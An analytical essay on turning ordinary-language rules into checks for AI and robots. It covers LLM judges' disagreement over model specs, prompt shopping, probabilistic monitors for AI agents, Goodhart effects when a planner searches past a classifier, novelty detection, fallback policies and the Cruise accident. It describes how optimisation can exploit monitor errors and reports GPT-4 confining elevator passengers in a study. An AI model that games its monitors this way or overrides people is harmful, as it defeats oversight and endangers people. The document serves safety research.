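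Some advocates of searching text collections argue that if a use never appears in them, it isn't part of the word's ordinary meaning. Tobia calls this the "Nonappearance Fallacy", because ordinary meaning extends beyond even very large datasets. The same mistake is easy to make with photographs. The city's 20,000 pictures include no walking robots, which doesn't show that people would refuse to call one a vehicle, but a network trained on those pictures may learn to identify vehicles by their wheels.

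Lee and Mouritsen, who favour the search method, reply that flaws in the design of Tobia's study explain the results and that the data leave out context. The point about context also applies to the city. Someone who labels a photograph of a powered wheelchair "vehicle" may not think a rule against vehicles in a park bans wheelchairs.

In David Turner's online game *No Vehicles in the Park*, players decide case by case whether something has broken the rule in its title. They give different answers even though the instructions tell them to ignore whether the violation should be allowed. Turner made the game to illustrate how hard it is to agree on rules for moderating online content. Players choose to take part, so their answers are not a representative survey of the public.

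Engineers commonly handle such disagreement by having five people label each photograph and keeping the majority's answer. But a three-to-two vote then produces the same label as a unanimous one, so the network cannot learn which photographs people disagreed about. The engineers could instead train it on the share of votes for "vehicle". A score of 0.6 would then predict that three people in five would say "vehicle", which is more useful, at least for machines like those in the training photographs.

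### What language models do when the wording changes

The engineers could also ask a language model, whose training text includes far more about vehicles than their photographs show. Some American judges have asked language models about disputed words. Judge Kevin Newsom, for example, asked for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" in a case about whether a contractor's landscaping insurance covered an in-ground trampoline.

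*Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested how stable such answers are. The researchers gave 138 short disputes based on real insurance contracts to 15 models, wording each dispute's question in nine ways. One phrasing asked whether John was covered, "yes or no", another reversed the order to "no or yes", and others asked whether the model agreed or disagreed that John was covered. The model reached the same conclusion under all nine phrasings in only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute. On the simplest phrasing, three models each gave the same answer to all 138 disputes.

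Current models should give more consistent answers than these figures suggest, because most of the models tested were small and the strongest was GPT-4 from 2023. GPT-4 was more consistent than the rest, and at least eight of its nine answers agreed in 68 of the 138 disputes. A double negative in one of the nine phrasings also made the figures worse, and people find double negatives hard too. But even without the four most disruptive phrasings, the answers were unanimous in only a third of cases.

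The researchers also compared the models with more than 1,300 people, who had given about 30 answers per dispute. GPT-4 came closest, matching the human majority 83 percent of the time on the simplest phrasing, using a cut-off that the researchers set with access to the human answers. Answering "covered" every time would have scored 61 percent. One of GPT-4's misses was an odd case in which a sculptor had filled a bath with paint, which leaked through the floor. The home insurance policy covered damage from a sudden "flow of water". Only 17 percent of people thought it covered the paint leak, but GPT-4 strongly favoured "covered".

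If small changes in wording change the answer, anyone who wants a particular result can rephrase the question until they get it. Purushothama and colleagues call this "prompt shopping". In a proof-gated system, the person who writes the question could decide what the verifier accepts. The city could fix one wording for every machine, which would make the answers repeatable but no more likely to be right.

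### Rules that developers write for their models

AI developers already rely on this kind of judgment. They write rules for their models' behavior in ordinary language, in documents with names such as "constitution" or "model spec", and have language models judge whether particular replies comply. Those judgments then help train the next model. These documents are much looser than a mathematical safety specification, but their words have the same problem as "vehicle".

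*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with "harm". The researchers asked GPT-4 to act as an elevator controller under Isaac Asimov's law that a robot may not let a human come to harm. After a passenger mentioned a lockdown against a deadly virus, GPT-4 locked a couple in the elevator to keep them safe when they asked for the lobby. It later let them out on the grounds that keeping them there would do more harm than good.

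To measure such differences, He and colleagues adapted 56 rules from the constitution for Anthropic's Claude models. Five openly available models judged whether the replies in 1,000 real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one judge disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. The figure was over 85 percent for a rule that replies must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit".

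They tried two remedies from legal practice. The first was to tell all the judges to use the same method of interpretation, such as reading the text narrowly. This usually reduced disagreement, by an amount that varied with the rule. The second was to reword the rule. To test this, they instructed one model to follow 12 methods of interpretation in turn, and measured disagreement on a scale from 0 (all 12 agree) to 1 (an even split). Average disagreement was 0.265 for a rule that replies must "discourage and oppose" torture and slavery, and 0.027 when the rule said instead that replies must not "promote or condone" them.

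The new wording probably works so well because most conversations have nothing to do with torture. A pasta recipe does nothing to oppose torture, so interpreters can disagree about whether it complies with the old rule, but it plainly doesn't promote torture. The rule became easier to apply partly because it now requires less. Most of the seven people who reviewed the change saw no substantial shift in meaning. But He and colleagues warn that more consistent judgments may not match what the rule-maker intended. The two-wheel definition of "vehicle", for example, would score a perfect 0 despite missing the intended meaning.

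Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, took pairs of values from a list of 3,307 and had language models write requests for which no reply could satisfy both values. They then collected answers from 12 leading models. Over 70,000 of the more than 300,000 requests produced substantially different behaviour across most of the models.

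They then gave OpenAI's complete model spec to three judges (Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) and asked them to label 5,000 replies from OpenAI's models as compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous. Claude labeled 48 percent non-compliant or ambiguous, and the other two labeled about 36 percent each that way.

| Judges | Same verdict |
|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet and o3 | 68% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% |
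| o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77% |

The judges' overall agreement was 0.42, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. In one case, a user asked an OpenAI model to rewrite a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust in youth slang and emojis, and the model declined. Gemini and Claude each found a relevant passage in the spec but disagreed about the refusal. Gemini judged it compliant because the spec lets the assistant push back politely against requests that go against the user's interests, while Claude judged it non-compliant because the spec allows the assistant to transform material that users provide.

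The requests were designed to create conflicts, so these rates don't apply to ordinary conversations. They mainly help drafters find weak spots. All five of OpenAI's models failed the compliance check in 9.7 percent of the cases where their answers differed most, compared with 0.7 percent where they answered alike. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the rules are at fault when five different replies all break them, and they found contradictions and unclear wording in several such cases. Comparing models, like comparing translations of a law, misses any assumption they all share.

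Training a model to obey rules doesn't necessarily make it good at judging compliance. *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that small reasoning models gave fewer unsafe answers after safety training, but one of them became steadily worse at judging whether an answer was safe, and another stayed close to chance. A separate classifier supplied the "correct" judgments, so strictly speaking, the experiment measured how well the models agreed with that classifier.

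Supporters and critics of rewording differ on whether disagreement among judges is a fault. He et al. want to reduce it because inconsistent judgments lead to unstable behaviour. Gur-Arieh et al. reply that disagreement can reflect several defensible moral positions, and that unanimity might be more worrying because nobody would notice that the rule had left a choice open. The answer depends on whether the rule-maker has decided what it wants. If the council has decided but expressed its decision badly, it should reword the rule. But the council has never considered walking robots, so if the engineers reworded the rule until every model gave the same answer, they would be making the council's decision for it.

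### Attaching probabilities to the terms

Treating a classifier's output as a yes-or-no premise discards its uncertainty. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that takes this uncertainty into account. The monitor checks each action that an AI agent proposes against a policy in Datalog, a simple rule language. Each basic fact has a probability or a range of probabilities. The monitor calculates the highest possible probability of a violation and blocks the action if it exceeds a set limit.

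In one of their examples, an agent is about to send an outside service text that draws on two earlier messages. A classifier estimates the chance that each message contains confidential information at 45 percent for one and 25 percent for the other. If the cut-off is 50 percent for each message, both count as harmless and the agent sends the text. But the chance that at least one is confidential is about 59 percent if the two are independent, and could be as high as 70 percent if they are not. A monitor that applied the 50 percent cut-off to the whole action would block it.

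The relationship between errors matters most when one check is supposed to back up another. Suppose the city adds a classifier that reads the supplier's description, and admits a machine only if both classifiers say it isn't a vehicle. In tests on real vehicles, the photograph classifier misses 2 percent and the text classifier misses 5 percent. If their errors are independent, both miss the same vehicle with probability 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001, or one in a thousand. But the test results are also consistent with this pattern:

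| | Text classifier misses | Text classifier catches | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Photograph classifier misses** | 2% | 0% | 2% |
| **Photograph classifier catches** | 3% | 95% | 98% |
| **Total** | 5% | 95% | 100% |

Here the text classifier misses every vehicle that the photograph classifier misses, so 2 percent of vehicles get past both. That is 20 times the estimate for independent errors. In general, for any two events A and B:

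P(A and B) ≤ the smaller of P(A) and P(B)

P(A or B) ≤ P(A) + P(B)

These limits hold regardless of how A and B are related. The worst case is quite plausible for the city, because the same engineers chose the training data for both classifiers with the same wheeled machines in mind, so both could easily misclassify a walking robot.

The calculation grows quickly with the number of facts, since n yes-or-no facts have 2ⁿ possible combinations. Solko-Breslin and colleagues therefore use an approximation that tracks only single facts and pairs, and they prove that its answer is never below the true maximum. They tested it on agent runs from two benchmarks, using tasks small enough to calculate the exact maximum. It blocked every run whose exact worst-case risk was above the limit, and at least 98 percent of the runs it blocked were above the limit. The results are good evidence that the method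 combines probabilities correctly, but they don't show whether a real classifier's probabilities are right, because the tests used randomly generated ones.

They recommend estimating the error rate of a tool such as a classifier by running it on a representative set of cases with known answers, counting the failures, and calculating an upper confidence limit. If the photograph classifier caught all 300 vehicles in such a test, the upper limit on its miss rate would be about 1 percent, with 95 percent confidence.

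Suppose that one vehicle in 1,000 is of a new kind, and the classifier misses every one. This raises its overall error rate by a tenth of a percentage point, an increase that a test on 300 vehicles would almost certainly fail to detect. The limit of 1 percent would still be reasonable for deliveries in general, but the error rate for deliveries by the new kind of vehicle would be 100 percent. The final bound is calculated from the classifiers' error rates, so if those rates describe familiar vehicles, the bound also describes familiar vehicles.

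The test also needs known answers. Nobody can count the robot as an error until somebody has decided whether it is a vehicle. It is also unclear what a 30 percent probability that the robot is a vehicle would mean. A probability that a file contains a telephone number expresses uncertainty about a fact, but the engineers may already know every relevant fact about the robot. The figure could be the probability that the council would decide the robot is a vehicle, or the share of residents who would call it one. Either would be useful, but the engineers would have to choose one and collect data on it.

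Worst-case probabilities also add up across deliveries, as errors in the world model do. Solko-Breslin and colleagues acknowledge that their bound can approach certainty over long runs, even when it starts from tiny probabilities. They also assume that an attacker can't influence when the classifiers fail, either because the inputs come from trusted sources or because the classifiers are robust to tampering. A planner that searches for fast deliveries can undermine this assumption even without an attacker.

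### Search and Goodhart's law

An error rate measures how often a classifier fails on a typical collection of plans. But the dispatcher compares many plans and carries out the fastest one that passes, so the plan it chooses isn't typical.

Suppose the classifier wrongly approves 1 plan in 10,000, and the dispatcher searches 100,000 plans for the morning's deliveries. On average, the classifier will wrongly approve ten of them. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong approval is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.995 percent.

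If those ten plans were no faster than the others, the dispatcher would pick one of them only about once in 10,000 mornings. But breaking the park rule saves time. Suppose every correctly approved plan takes at least 20 minutes, while each of the ten takes 12 minutes by sending a heavy machine through the park. The ten are then the fastest plans on the list, so the dispatcher is certain to choose one of them, even though the classifier wrongly approves only 1 plan in 10,000.

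The errors would probably come in clusters. Thousands of plans may use the same robot, and if the classifier misjudges that robot, they all pass. On another day there may be no errors, so the average is still ten. A wider search is more likely to turn up an unusual machine or load. It may also find plans that change the classifier's output without making the delivery safer. For example, if the dispatcher can choose how to pack the robot, it may find that a tarpaulin over the motor lowers the robot's score.

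Reducing the error rate helps, but to keep the chance of wrongly approving any of 100,000 plans below 1 percent, the engineers would need an error rate of about 1 in 10 million. Showing this with 95 percent confidence would take about 30 million labelled plans with no errors, and those plans would still come from the familiar collection.

This is an example of Goodhart's law. In a 1970s discussion of monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. Among ordinary plans, a low vehicle score is a good sign that the plan is acceptable. The dispatcher weakens that connection by selecting the fastest plans that pass, because plans that take forbidden shortcuts and pass by mistake are among the fastest. The connection weakens further when the search reaches plans unlike any in the training data, where nobody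 has checked that a low score indicates an acceptable plan.

A written definition has the same weakness, as the one-wheeled motorised barrow showed. A trained network might well do better there, since the barrow looks a lot like other small vehicles. But an auditor can read "at least two wheels" and think of the barrow in advance, while a network's mistakes are hidden in millions of numerical settings, so the engineers may not discover them before the dispatcher does.

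They could have the dispatcher choose at random from the 1,000 fastest approved plans instead of always choosing the fastest. If ten of those plans, including the fastest, are wrongly approved, the chance of carrying one out falls from certainty to 1 percent, though deliveries would be slower. But if the classifier has misjudged the cargo robot, and the robot appears in 900 of the 1,000 plans, the chance is still 90 percent.

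## Noticing that a case is new and falling back to a cautious action

The checks described so far all take place before the robot sets off. Some new case will eventually get past them, so the engineers add software that monitors the robot during each delivery. When this software detects something new, the robot switches to a simple, cautious routine, such as stopping. It can do this before anyone has decided what the new thing is, just as a park keeper can make a walking robot wait at the gate without knowing whether it counts as a vehicle.

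The plan can fail if the software does not notice that the case is new, or if the cautious routine is dangerous in that case.

### What could reveal a new case

A case may be new because the input is unlike the classifier's training data. None of the city's 20,000 photographs shows a machine with legs, so software that compares each new picture with the old ones could flag the first photograph of the cargo robot.

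Sometimes the input looks familiar, but what happens next contradicts the world model. The engineers assumed that nobody in the park moves faster than 3 metres per second. A sprinter may look like anybody else in a single photograph, but two photographs taken half a second apart show a speed above that limit.

The hardest cases defeat the rule's purpose even though every sensor reading is ordinary and every prediction holds. Suppose the dispatcher sends 200 handcarts through the park in one morning. Each is a familiar machine that moves as predicted, and a two-line proof is enough to admit it, but together they make the main path unusable for everyone else. The engineers could set an alarm for the number of carts, but only if they thought of crowding as a problem first.

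| What is new | What could reveal it | Example | Can a monitor catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The input | Comparison with the training data | A photograph of a walking robot | Often, if it looks different enough |
| The behaviour | Comparison with the world model's predictions | A sprinter | Yes, if the model makes a prediction and a sensor can test it |
| Only the effect on the rule's aim | Somebody who knows what the rule is for | 200 handcarts in one morning | No, unless somebody has thought to measure it |

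A case's row in the table depends on what the system tracks and what its model assumes. The guide dog accident is in the last row because it contradicted none of the model's predictions. It would have been in the middle row if the robot had tracked dogs and the model had assumed that guide dogs stay beside their owners.

### The limits of novelty detection

Researchers call flagging unfamiliar inputs "out-of-distribution detection". The distribution is the mix of machines, places and weather that the training examples came from. A detector usually has to learn from familiar examples alone, because there are no photographs of machines that haven't been built yet.

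Fang (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, studies when a method can learn to detect inputs that come from a different distribution than its training data. The paper uses a standard framework in which a method succeeds if, given enough examples, it almost always comes close to the best achievable accuracy. Fang proves several impossibility theorems for settings where no method can do this, however many examples it has.

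Suppose, for example, that a supplier may start selling handcarts with a motor hidden in the frame, which look exactly like ordinary handcarts in a photograph. The detector should accept every picture of a handcart in a city where the supplier never does so, but it would do better to reject them all in a city where nine out of ten new handcarts have hidden motors. Both cities took their training photographs before any such handcart existed, so the photographs are the same, and the same method produces the same detector. That detector must do badly in at least one of the cities, and training it on more pictures of old handcarts would not help.

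Fang notes that some conditions of the theorems may not hold in practice, and works out exactly when detection is learnable in several practical settings. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider the existing theory highly pessimistic about a technique that works reasonably well. They distinguish uniform learnability, where one fixed number of examples must be enough for every problem in a class, from non-uniform learnability, where the number may depend on the problem. Several negative results become positive under the weaker, non-uniform requirement, and Garov and Chaudhuri provide algorithms for the learnable cases. These results are more useful for building a detector than for certifying one, because engineers who don't know which problem they face may not know when they have enough examples.

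False alarms are a more common problem. Suppose the robot's detector checks one image per second and wrongly flags a familiar scene once in every 1,000 checks. In a ten-hour day it makes 36,000 checks and raises about 36 false alarms. If it also detects one new kind of object that day, only about one alarm in 37 is genuine. The engineers will be tempted to make the detector less sensitive, which would cause it to miss more new objects.

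A detector that examines one image at a time also misses evidence from neighboring frames. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) describes a network that gives an object in a video frame an 83 percent probability of being a pedestrian. In the next frame, which looks the same to a human, the network gives the object a 26 percent probability of being human and a 67 percent probability of being a road sign. Each frame may look familiar on its own, but a person can't become a road sign between frames, so a monitor that compares the two can detect that something is wrong.

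### Monitoring the assumptions of a proof

Dalrymple applies this kind of check to safety proofs in the founding thesis of ARIA's programme. A typical guarantee there has the form "if condition A holds now, the probability of B later lies within a certain range". If A is false, the theorem remains true but guarantees nothing about B. Dalrymple therefore proposes run-time monitoring of the sensor readings and estimates that a safety proof relies on, even if engineers have verified the whole network in advance. Ammann keeps this monitoring in the revised thesis as an extra layer of defence.

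The cargo robot's 4-metre braking distance assumes that people move at no more than 3 metres per second and that the robot can stop in one second, within 1 metre. A monitor can measure how fast people are moving and how far the robot travels each time it brakes. If the robot slides for 1.5 metres on wet leaves, the monitor detects that the assumption about stopping has failed.

An alarm can be correct but come too late. Suppose a sprinter comes round a hedge 5 metres away, running towards the robot at 6 metres per second. The robot needs one second to stop, and in that time the sprinter covers 6 metres and the robot 1, so the robot should have started braking when they were 7 metres apart. By the time the monitor detects that the speed assumption is false, the robot can no longer keep the guarantee.

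In an example about self-driving cars, Dalrymple and colleagues therefore ask for monitors that trigger backup action in advance. These monitors check whether the car is still within its operating domain, the conditions under which the assumptions behind its safety proof are meant to hold. The robot's operating domain might be daylight, temperatures above freezing and paths at least 3 metres wide. Daylight fades gradually, so the robot has time to return to the depot before dark.

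A narrow operating domain produces fewer surprises. Burton and colleagues report that developers restrict driverless city cars to areas for which they have detailed maps and test data, which makes the cars less useful. But developers also choose the terms that define the domain in advance, so on the day of a brass band festival the park may be light, warm and wide enough for the robot and still be unlike anything the engineers considered. Burton and colleagues think a complete specification of city traffic is impossible, partly because people will change their behaviour as they get used to automated vehicles.

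Delgrange suggests that the verifier should also track how much confidence to place in its guarantees as the agent gathers data. When the safety margin becomes too small, the verifier could reject risky changes to the agent's behaviour or send the agent to explore the critical areas. Exploration makes sense in an empty warehouse, but a robot that is unsure how people behave should not explore around them.

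### Switching to a backup

Dalrymple's thesis calls for a backup policy, which takes over when the system can no longer verify its main policy. The backup performs less well but has stronger guarantees of satisfying the safety specification in a wider variety of situations.

In the driving example, Dalrymple and colleagues also require less of the backup. The car's full specification is a "rulebook", a set of rules ranked by priority. In scenarios the designers didn't plan for, the car only has to satisfy a smaller core of rules, and the proof of this rests on weaker assumptions about its surroundings. There may be several levels of backup. For the cargo robot, the full specification might require it to keep to the right, give way to pedestrians, stay off the grass and avoid hitting people, while the backup only requires it to avoid hitting people.

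The robot needs a backup plan before its main plan fails, because afterwards there may be no safe way to stop. One solution is to approve each step only if a verifier proves that the robot could still stop safely after taking it. Before the robot walks to the next bend, the verifier looks for a proof that the robot could stop there without hitting anyone who comes round the corner. If the verifier finds no proof, runs out of time or returns "unknown", the robot stops where it is, relying on the proof from the previous step.

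That earlier proof has assumptions too. If the main plan and the proof about stopping both depend on the robot's camera, the robot loses both when the camera fails. A backup should therefore share as few dependencies as possible with the main policy. In an unanticipated case, though, nobody knows beforehand which part will fail.

Research on training backup policies belonged to the part of the programme that ARIA cancelled.

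### When doing nothing is safe

The dispatcher's simplest backup is to refuse, which keeps the robot in the depot when there is no proof. The worst that usually happens is a late parcel. Refusal is also a good default for a machine that synthesizes DNA to order or an AI agent about to make a payment. In each case, refusing changes little, and somebody can look at the request later.

Stopping is much riskier for a robot halfway across a tram line. A ventilator that can't verify its next action can't safely pause, because the patient needs to breathe. An AI agent that halts while moving a database may already have deleted the old copy without finishing the new one.

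False alarms make this worse. Suppose the robot crosses the tram line 40 times a day and spends five seconds on the tracks each time, or 200 seconds in all. With one false alarm every 1,000 seconds, it will stop on the tracks about once every five days. The engineers could let it step onto the tracks only with a proof that it can get all the way across, and make walking on the cautious action if an alarm goes off on the way. The backup would then depend on one more term, "on the tracks", because the robot would need a reliable way to tell when it is there.

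If the verifier in a proof-gated system can't find a proof for any action, the robot still does something, usually standing still, which nobody has proved safe. Burton and colleagues argue similarly that because a driverless car has no driver to take over, its specification must cover what it should do in every situation, including those where it may be unable to reach a completely safe state.

One example specification in Dalrymple's thesis treats inaction as harmless by definition. It limits the probability that an AI controller harms someone who would have been unharmed if the controller had done nothing. A controller that does nothing always satisfies this, but engineers have to decide what counts as doing nothing. For a ventilator, it could mean switching off or repeating the last setting. These have very different consequences for the patient, and the ordinary meaning of "do nothing"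 doesn't determine which is right.

### The Cruise accident

On 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi in San Francisco dragged an injured pedestrian while carrying out a manoeuvre meant to improve safety. The engineering firm Exponent reconstructed the accident for an investigation report that Cruise (2024) filed with the California Public Utilities Commission.

The taxi and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light. After the light turned green, a pedestrian began to cross on the far side of the junction, against the signal. She passed through the taxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph and threw her into the taxi's path, and the Nissan's driver fled. The taxi braked just before impact but hit her at 18.6 mph, and its front wheel ran over her.

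The taxi stopped. Less than a tenth of a second later it moved again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

Cruise's engineers had written a collision procedure in which the software estimated how serious the collision was and which side of the car had been hit. The car was meant to make an emergency stop after a serious frontal collision like this one, and to move out of traffic and stop in the outermost lane after a less serious side impact. Just before the impact, the laser sensors that the software used to locate objects could detect only the pedestrian's raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. The software therefore located her beside the car and selected the response of pulling over.

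The taxi was already in the outermost lane, but an error in its map led the software to reject that position. Exponent found no evidence that a hardware failure or software fault contributed to the accident. It judged that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the pedestrian too, but that an alert one would have noticed the impact and not driven on without investigating.

Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, argues that the taxi had enough information to stay where it was. Its software had tracked the pedestrian for more than half a minute, and a camera had recorded the Nissan hitting her. Then the tracking failed, and the taxi behaved as if she were no longer there. A monitor built on the simple assumption that people don't vanish could have raised an alarm. Koopman thinks the taxi should at least have needed approval from Cruise's remote staff before it moved again.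 The staff connected within about five seconds, but by then the taxi was already pulling over.

A much cruder check ended the manoeuvre. The pedestrian's body resisted the taxi's motion, and the left rear wheel's movement stopped matching that of the other wheels. About four seconds after the taxi had moved off, this mismatch triggered a fallback that stopped it. Otherwise, according to Koopman, the taxi might have dragged her for up to 100 feet. The check compared the wheels' movement with their expected movement and used no information about pedestrians, so it caught a case that the software for detecting people had missed.

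The accident was the first time a Cruise car had injured a pedestrian in over five million miles of driving, so road testing had given little warning. Koopman reports that Cruise staff called the idea of tracking a pedestrian through such an impact "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical".

### What counts as a safe stop

The taxi was pulling over to reach what the industry calls a "minimal risk condition". Koopman explains that the standard definition requires only a stable, stopped condition meant to reduce the risk of a crash, not the state with the least possible risk. A car at the edge of the road is usually safer than one in the middle of traffic, so engineers could treat pulling over as a safe way to stop, but with a person under the car, it was about the most dangerous thing the taxi could do.

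The accident happened partly because the software misclassified a frontal impact as a side impact. If it had classified the impact correctly, the car would have made an emergency stop, so the designers had provided for something close to this case. But the procedure also assumed that the side and severity of an impact were enough to decide whether the car could safely move, and even after a real side impact, somebody may be lying under a wheel. Koopman proposes the stricter condition that the car should not move until it is clear where all nearby pedestrians and other vulnerable road users are, including anybody who may be underneath it.

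Staying put is not always safe either. When the taxi stopped, one of its tyres was resting on the pedestrian's leg. Emergency crews asked the remote staff to keep the car still until they had freed her, which was the right choice. If the car had been on fire or on a railway line, keeping it still might have been wrong. "Safe stop" therefore has a core and a penumbra, just as "vehicle" does. A stop in an empty parking bay is in the core, but a stop in the chaos after an accident, when a clear definition matters most, can easily fall in the penumbra.

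On 24 October 2023, after the accident, California suspended Cruise's permit to operate without drivers and accused the company of failing to disclose the dragging. Cruise paused its driverless service everywhere, recalled 950 vehicles and developed an update that, according to the company, would have kept the taxi stationary. As part of a settlement, it also offered the state commission better data on collisions and minimal risk conditions. Regulators could use such data to see how often a supposedly safe stop causes trouble, even when nobody is hurt.

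Koopman recommends that cars wait briefly for remote help after any collision they detect, even if that blocks the road. The public and the press had criticized the company heavily when its taxis got stuck in traffic, and Koopman suspects this influenced the decision to make them move so quickly.

### How few terms a backup can use

A defender of backup policies can reply that a backup needs far fewer terms than a full specification, so engineers can test each term more thoroughly. Ten yes-or-no conditions have 1,024 possible combinations, while two have only four. A system can apply the rule "Brake if anything is within 4 metres" without identifying the thing as a person, a dog or a walking robot.

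The Cruise accident partly supports this reply. After a collision, the taxi's software treated everything except motor vehicles and other large objects as a vulnerable person. Exponent therefore concluded that the software's trouble recognizing the pedestrian as a pedestrian did not contribute to the decision to pull over. Both the broad category and the simple comparison of wheel movements worked.

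But the taxi had to choose between two responses based on where the impact was, and that was the term that failed. A machine with only one fallback response doesn't have to choose, but that response will be wrong in some places, such as on a tram line. If the engineers add an exception for tram lines, they also add a term that a sensor can get wrong or that may not clearly apply to a new case.

Cruise's plans for malfunctions show the same trade-off. A car with a moderate fault would pull over to a safe place at the side of the road. If it lost part of its main driving system, it would slow down gradually while avoiding junctions and other high-risk areas. If it lost the whole system, it would stop quickly in its lane. Stopping in the lane is the easiest response to carry out with damaged equipment because the car doesn't have to identify a safe place, but for the same reason it could stop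 on a level crossing.

The cargo robot is slow, and the engineers can choose routes that avoid the tram line, so stopping is probably a good enough fallback almost everywhere in the park. The robot will then wait until somebody decides whether it may continue.

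## Asking people to decide the case

The cargo robot is waiting at the park gate, and the monitoring software has sent a person the question of whether the robot may enter. The engineers have to choose in advance who that person is and what the verifier does with the answer.

### How the question and the answer travel

In letters to Senator Edward Markey in early 2026, several companies that run driverless vehicles described how their vehicles ask people for advice. A truck run by Aurora (2026) can ask a remote specialist about, for example, an unusual road closure. If nobody replies, it carries out a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo's taxis ask when a situation is ambiguous, sometimes even when they could confidently proceed. According to Waymo's letter, advice arrives in "a matter of seconds" on average. The car keeps driving itself while it waits and usually resolves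 its question before anybody answers. It can also reject the advice.

Waymo certifies its remote staff for particular types of request, from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. A senior team deals with collisions and the police. All seven companies that Senator Edward J. Markey questioned refused to disclose how often their vehicles need help, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, so it is hard to know how much the cars depend on remote staff. Waymo wrote that its requests per mile have fallen materially, but gave no figures.

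Unlike a driverless car, which may still proceed on its own judgement if it gets no reply, the dispatcher must keep to its backup policy until a person supplies what is missing from the proof.

Sometimes a proof fails because a fact is missing. The delivery drone stayed out because its wheel count was blank, so a clerk can look at the drone, enter 0 and run the verifier again. An official could also enter ¬vehicle(robot) as a fact, and the verifier would accept it, but the official would have recorded a decision about the rule as if it were an observation.

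The council could instead write a new definition, such as one that counts any motorised machine over 100 kilograms as a vehicle. This would settle the question for every machine in the inventory, so it would need the council's authority and take the longest.

A park manager could also give the robot permission to use the main path until noon. The engineers would have to provide for this by changing what the dispatcher must prove:

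¬vehicle(x) ∨ permitted(x, t)

The symbol ∨ means "or", and permitted(x, t) is true if an authorised person has allowed machine x into the park at time t. The proof then shows that somebody gave permission. It leaves open whether the robot is a vehicle, which is accurate because the council has not considered that question. Similarly, remote staff at May Mobility, another driverless-car company, can approve choices that take a car outside its pre-approved behaviour.

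A proof can be valid even if it relies on a person's wrong answer. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary NTSB report, describes how a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped on 12 January 2026 for a school bus that was picking up children. The car sent an agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent replied "No", although the bus was flashing red lights and had its stop arms out, and the car drove past it. Nobody was hurt. In a proof-gated car, the agent's "No" would have become a premise, and the verifier would have accepted a valid proof that the car could go.

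The companies say that their cars ignore dangerous advice, and Markey's office thinks this incident casts doubt on that. A car can reject a suggested path if its sensors show a cyclist there, but when it asks a question because it is unsure, it has little basis for rejecting the reply.

### The judge's duty to decide

Judges often can't pass a hard question to someone else. Under article 4 of the French Civil Code, a judge who refuses to decide a case on the pretext that the law is silent, obscure or insufficient can be prosecuted for denial of justice. Under the Swiss Civil Code of 1907, a judge who finds no answer in statute or custom must apply the rule they would make as a legislator.

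A verifier has no such duty. If it finds no proof, it can report that and stop.

The duty makes sense because refusing to decide a lawsuit helps one side. If a court declined to rule on whether a landowner may block a footpath, the path would stay blocked and the landowner would in effect win. A verifier's refusal also helps one side. When the verifier finds no proof, the machine stays outside, and the delivery company loses just as it would if the council had ruled against it. Keeping it outside is a sensible default, but it means somebody can lose without anyone having considered their case.

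Judges have defaults too, mostly for missing facts. If nobody can show who broke a fence, the side with the burden of proof loses. When the wording of a criminal law is doubtful, a court can default to not convicting, as the Supreme Court did in *McBoyle*. But a civil court that finds no rule for the case must still decide it, usually giving reasons the losing side can challenge.

A verifier under the same duty would have to make up a premise. It would be better to put the duty on the people who receive the question, for instance by requiring the park manager to answer within an hour and the council to discuss the matter at its next meeting. Without a deadline, a temporary refusal could last for years.

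### Two attempts to ask the lawmaker

Before France adopted article 4, it tried the opposite arrangement, in which judges sent doubtful questions back to the legislature. Prussia also tried a version of this.

The Prussian General Code of 1794 had more than 17,000 provisions, because its drafters wanted to settle as much as possible in advance. One of them required healthy mothers to breastfeed their own children, and another let the father decide for how long. Judges could give a provision only the meaning that was clear from its words, its context or its immediate and undoubted reason. If the meaning was still doubtful, the judge had to put the question to a law commission, without naming the parties, and base the judgment on its answer. If no provision covered the case, the judge had to decide from the code's general principles and its rules for similar cases, and report the gap to the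 head of the justice system.

Waiting for the commission delayed trials. In 1798, four years after the code took effect, the king ended the referrals. From then on, judges interpreted doubtful provisions themselves and reported the problem afterwards so that lawmakers could correct the text.

The French revolutionaries distrusted judges because the high courts of the old monarchy had obstructed reform. A law of August 1790 told the courts to turn to the legislature whenever they thought it necessary to interpret a law or make a new one. Later that year, a second law made referral compulsory in some cases. A new national tribunal could quash judgments that broke the law. If it had quashed two judgments in a case and a third court then decided the same way, the legislature had to issue a decree on what the law meant. Both procedures were known as the *référé législatif*.

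Judges could use the optional procedure to avoid awkward decisions, while the parties waited for an assembly that was busy with a revolution and a war. The assembly was also deciding lawsuits between known people under rules it announced after the event. Jean-Étienne-Marie Portalis, one of the drafters of the Civil Code, thought that forcing judges to go back to the legislature was disastrous. Article 4 of the Code ended the optional procedure. The compulsory one survived in altered forms until 1837, when a new law gave the final decision to the Court of Cassation, the tribunal's successor.

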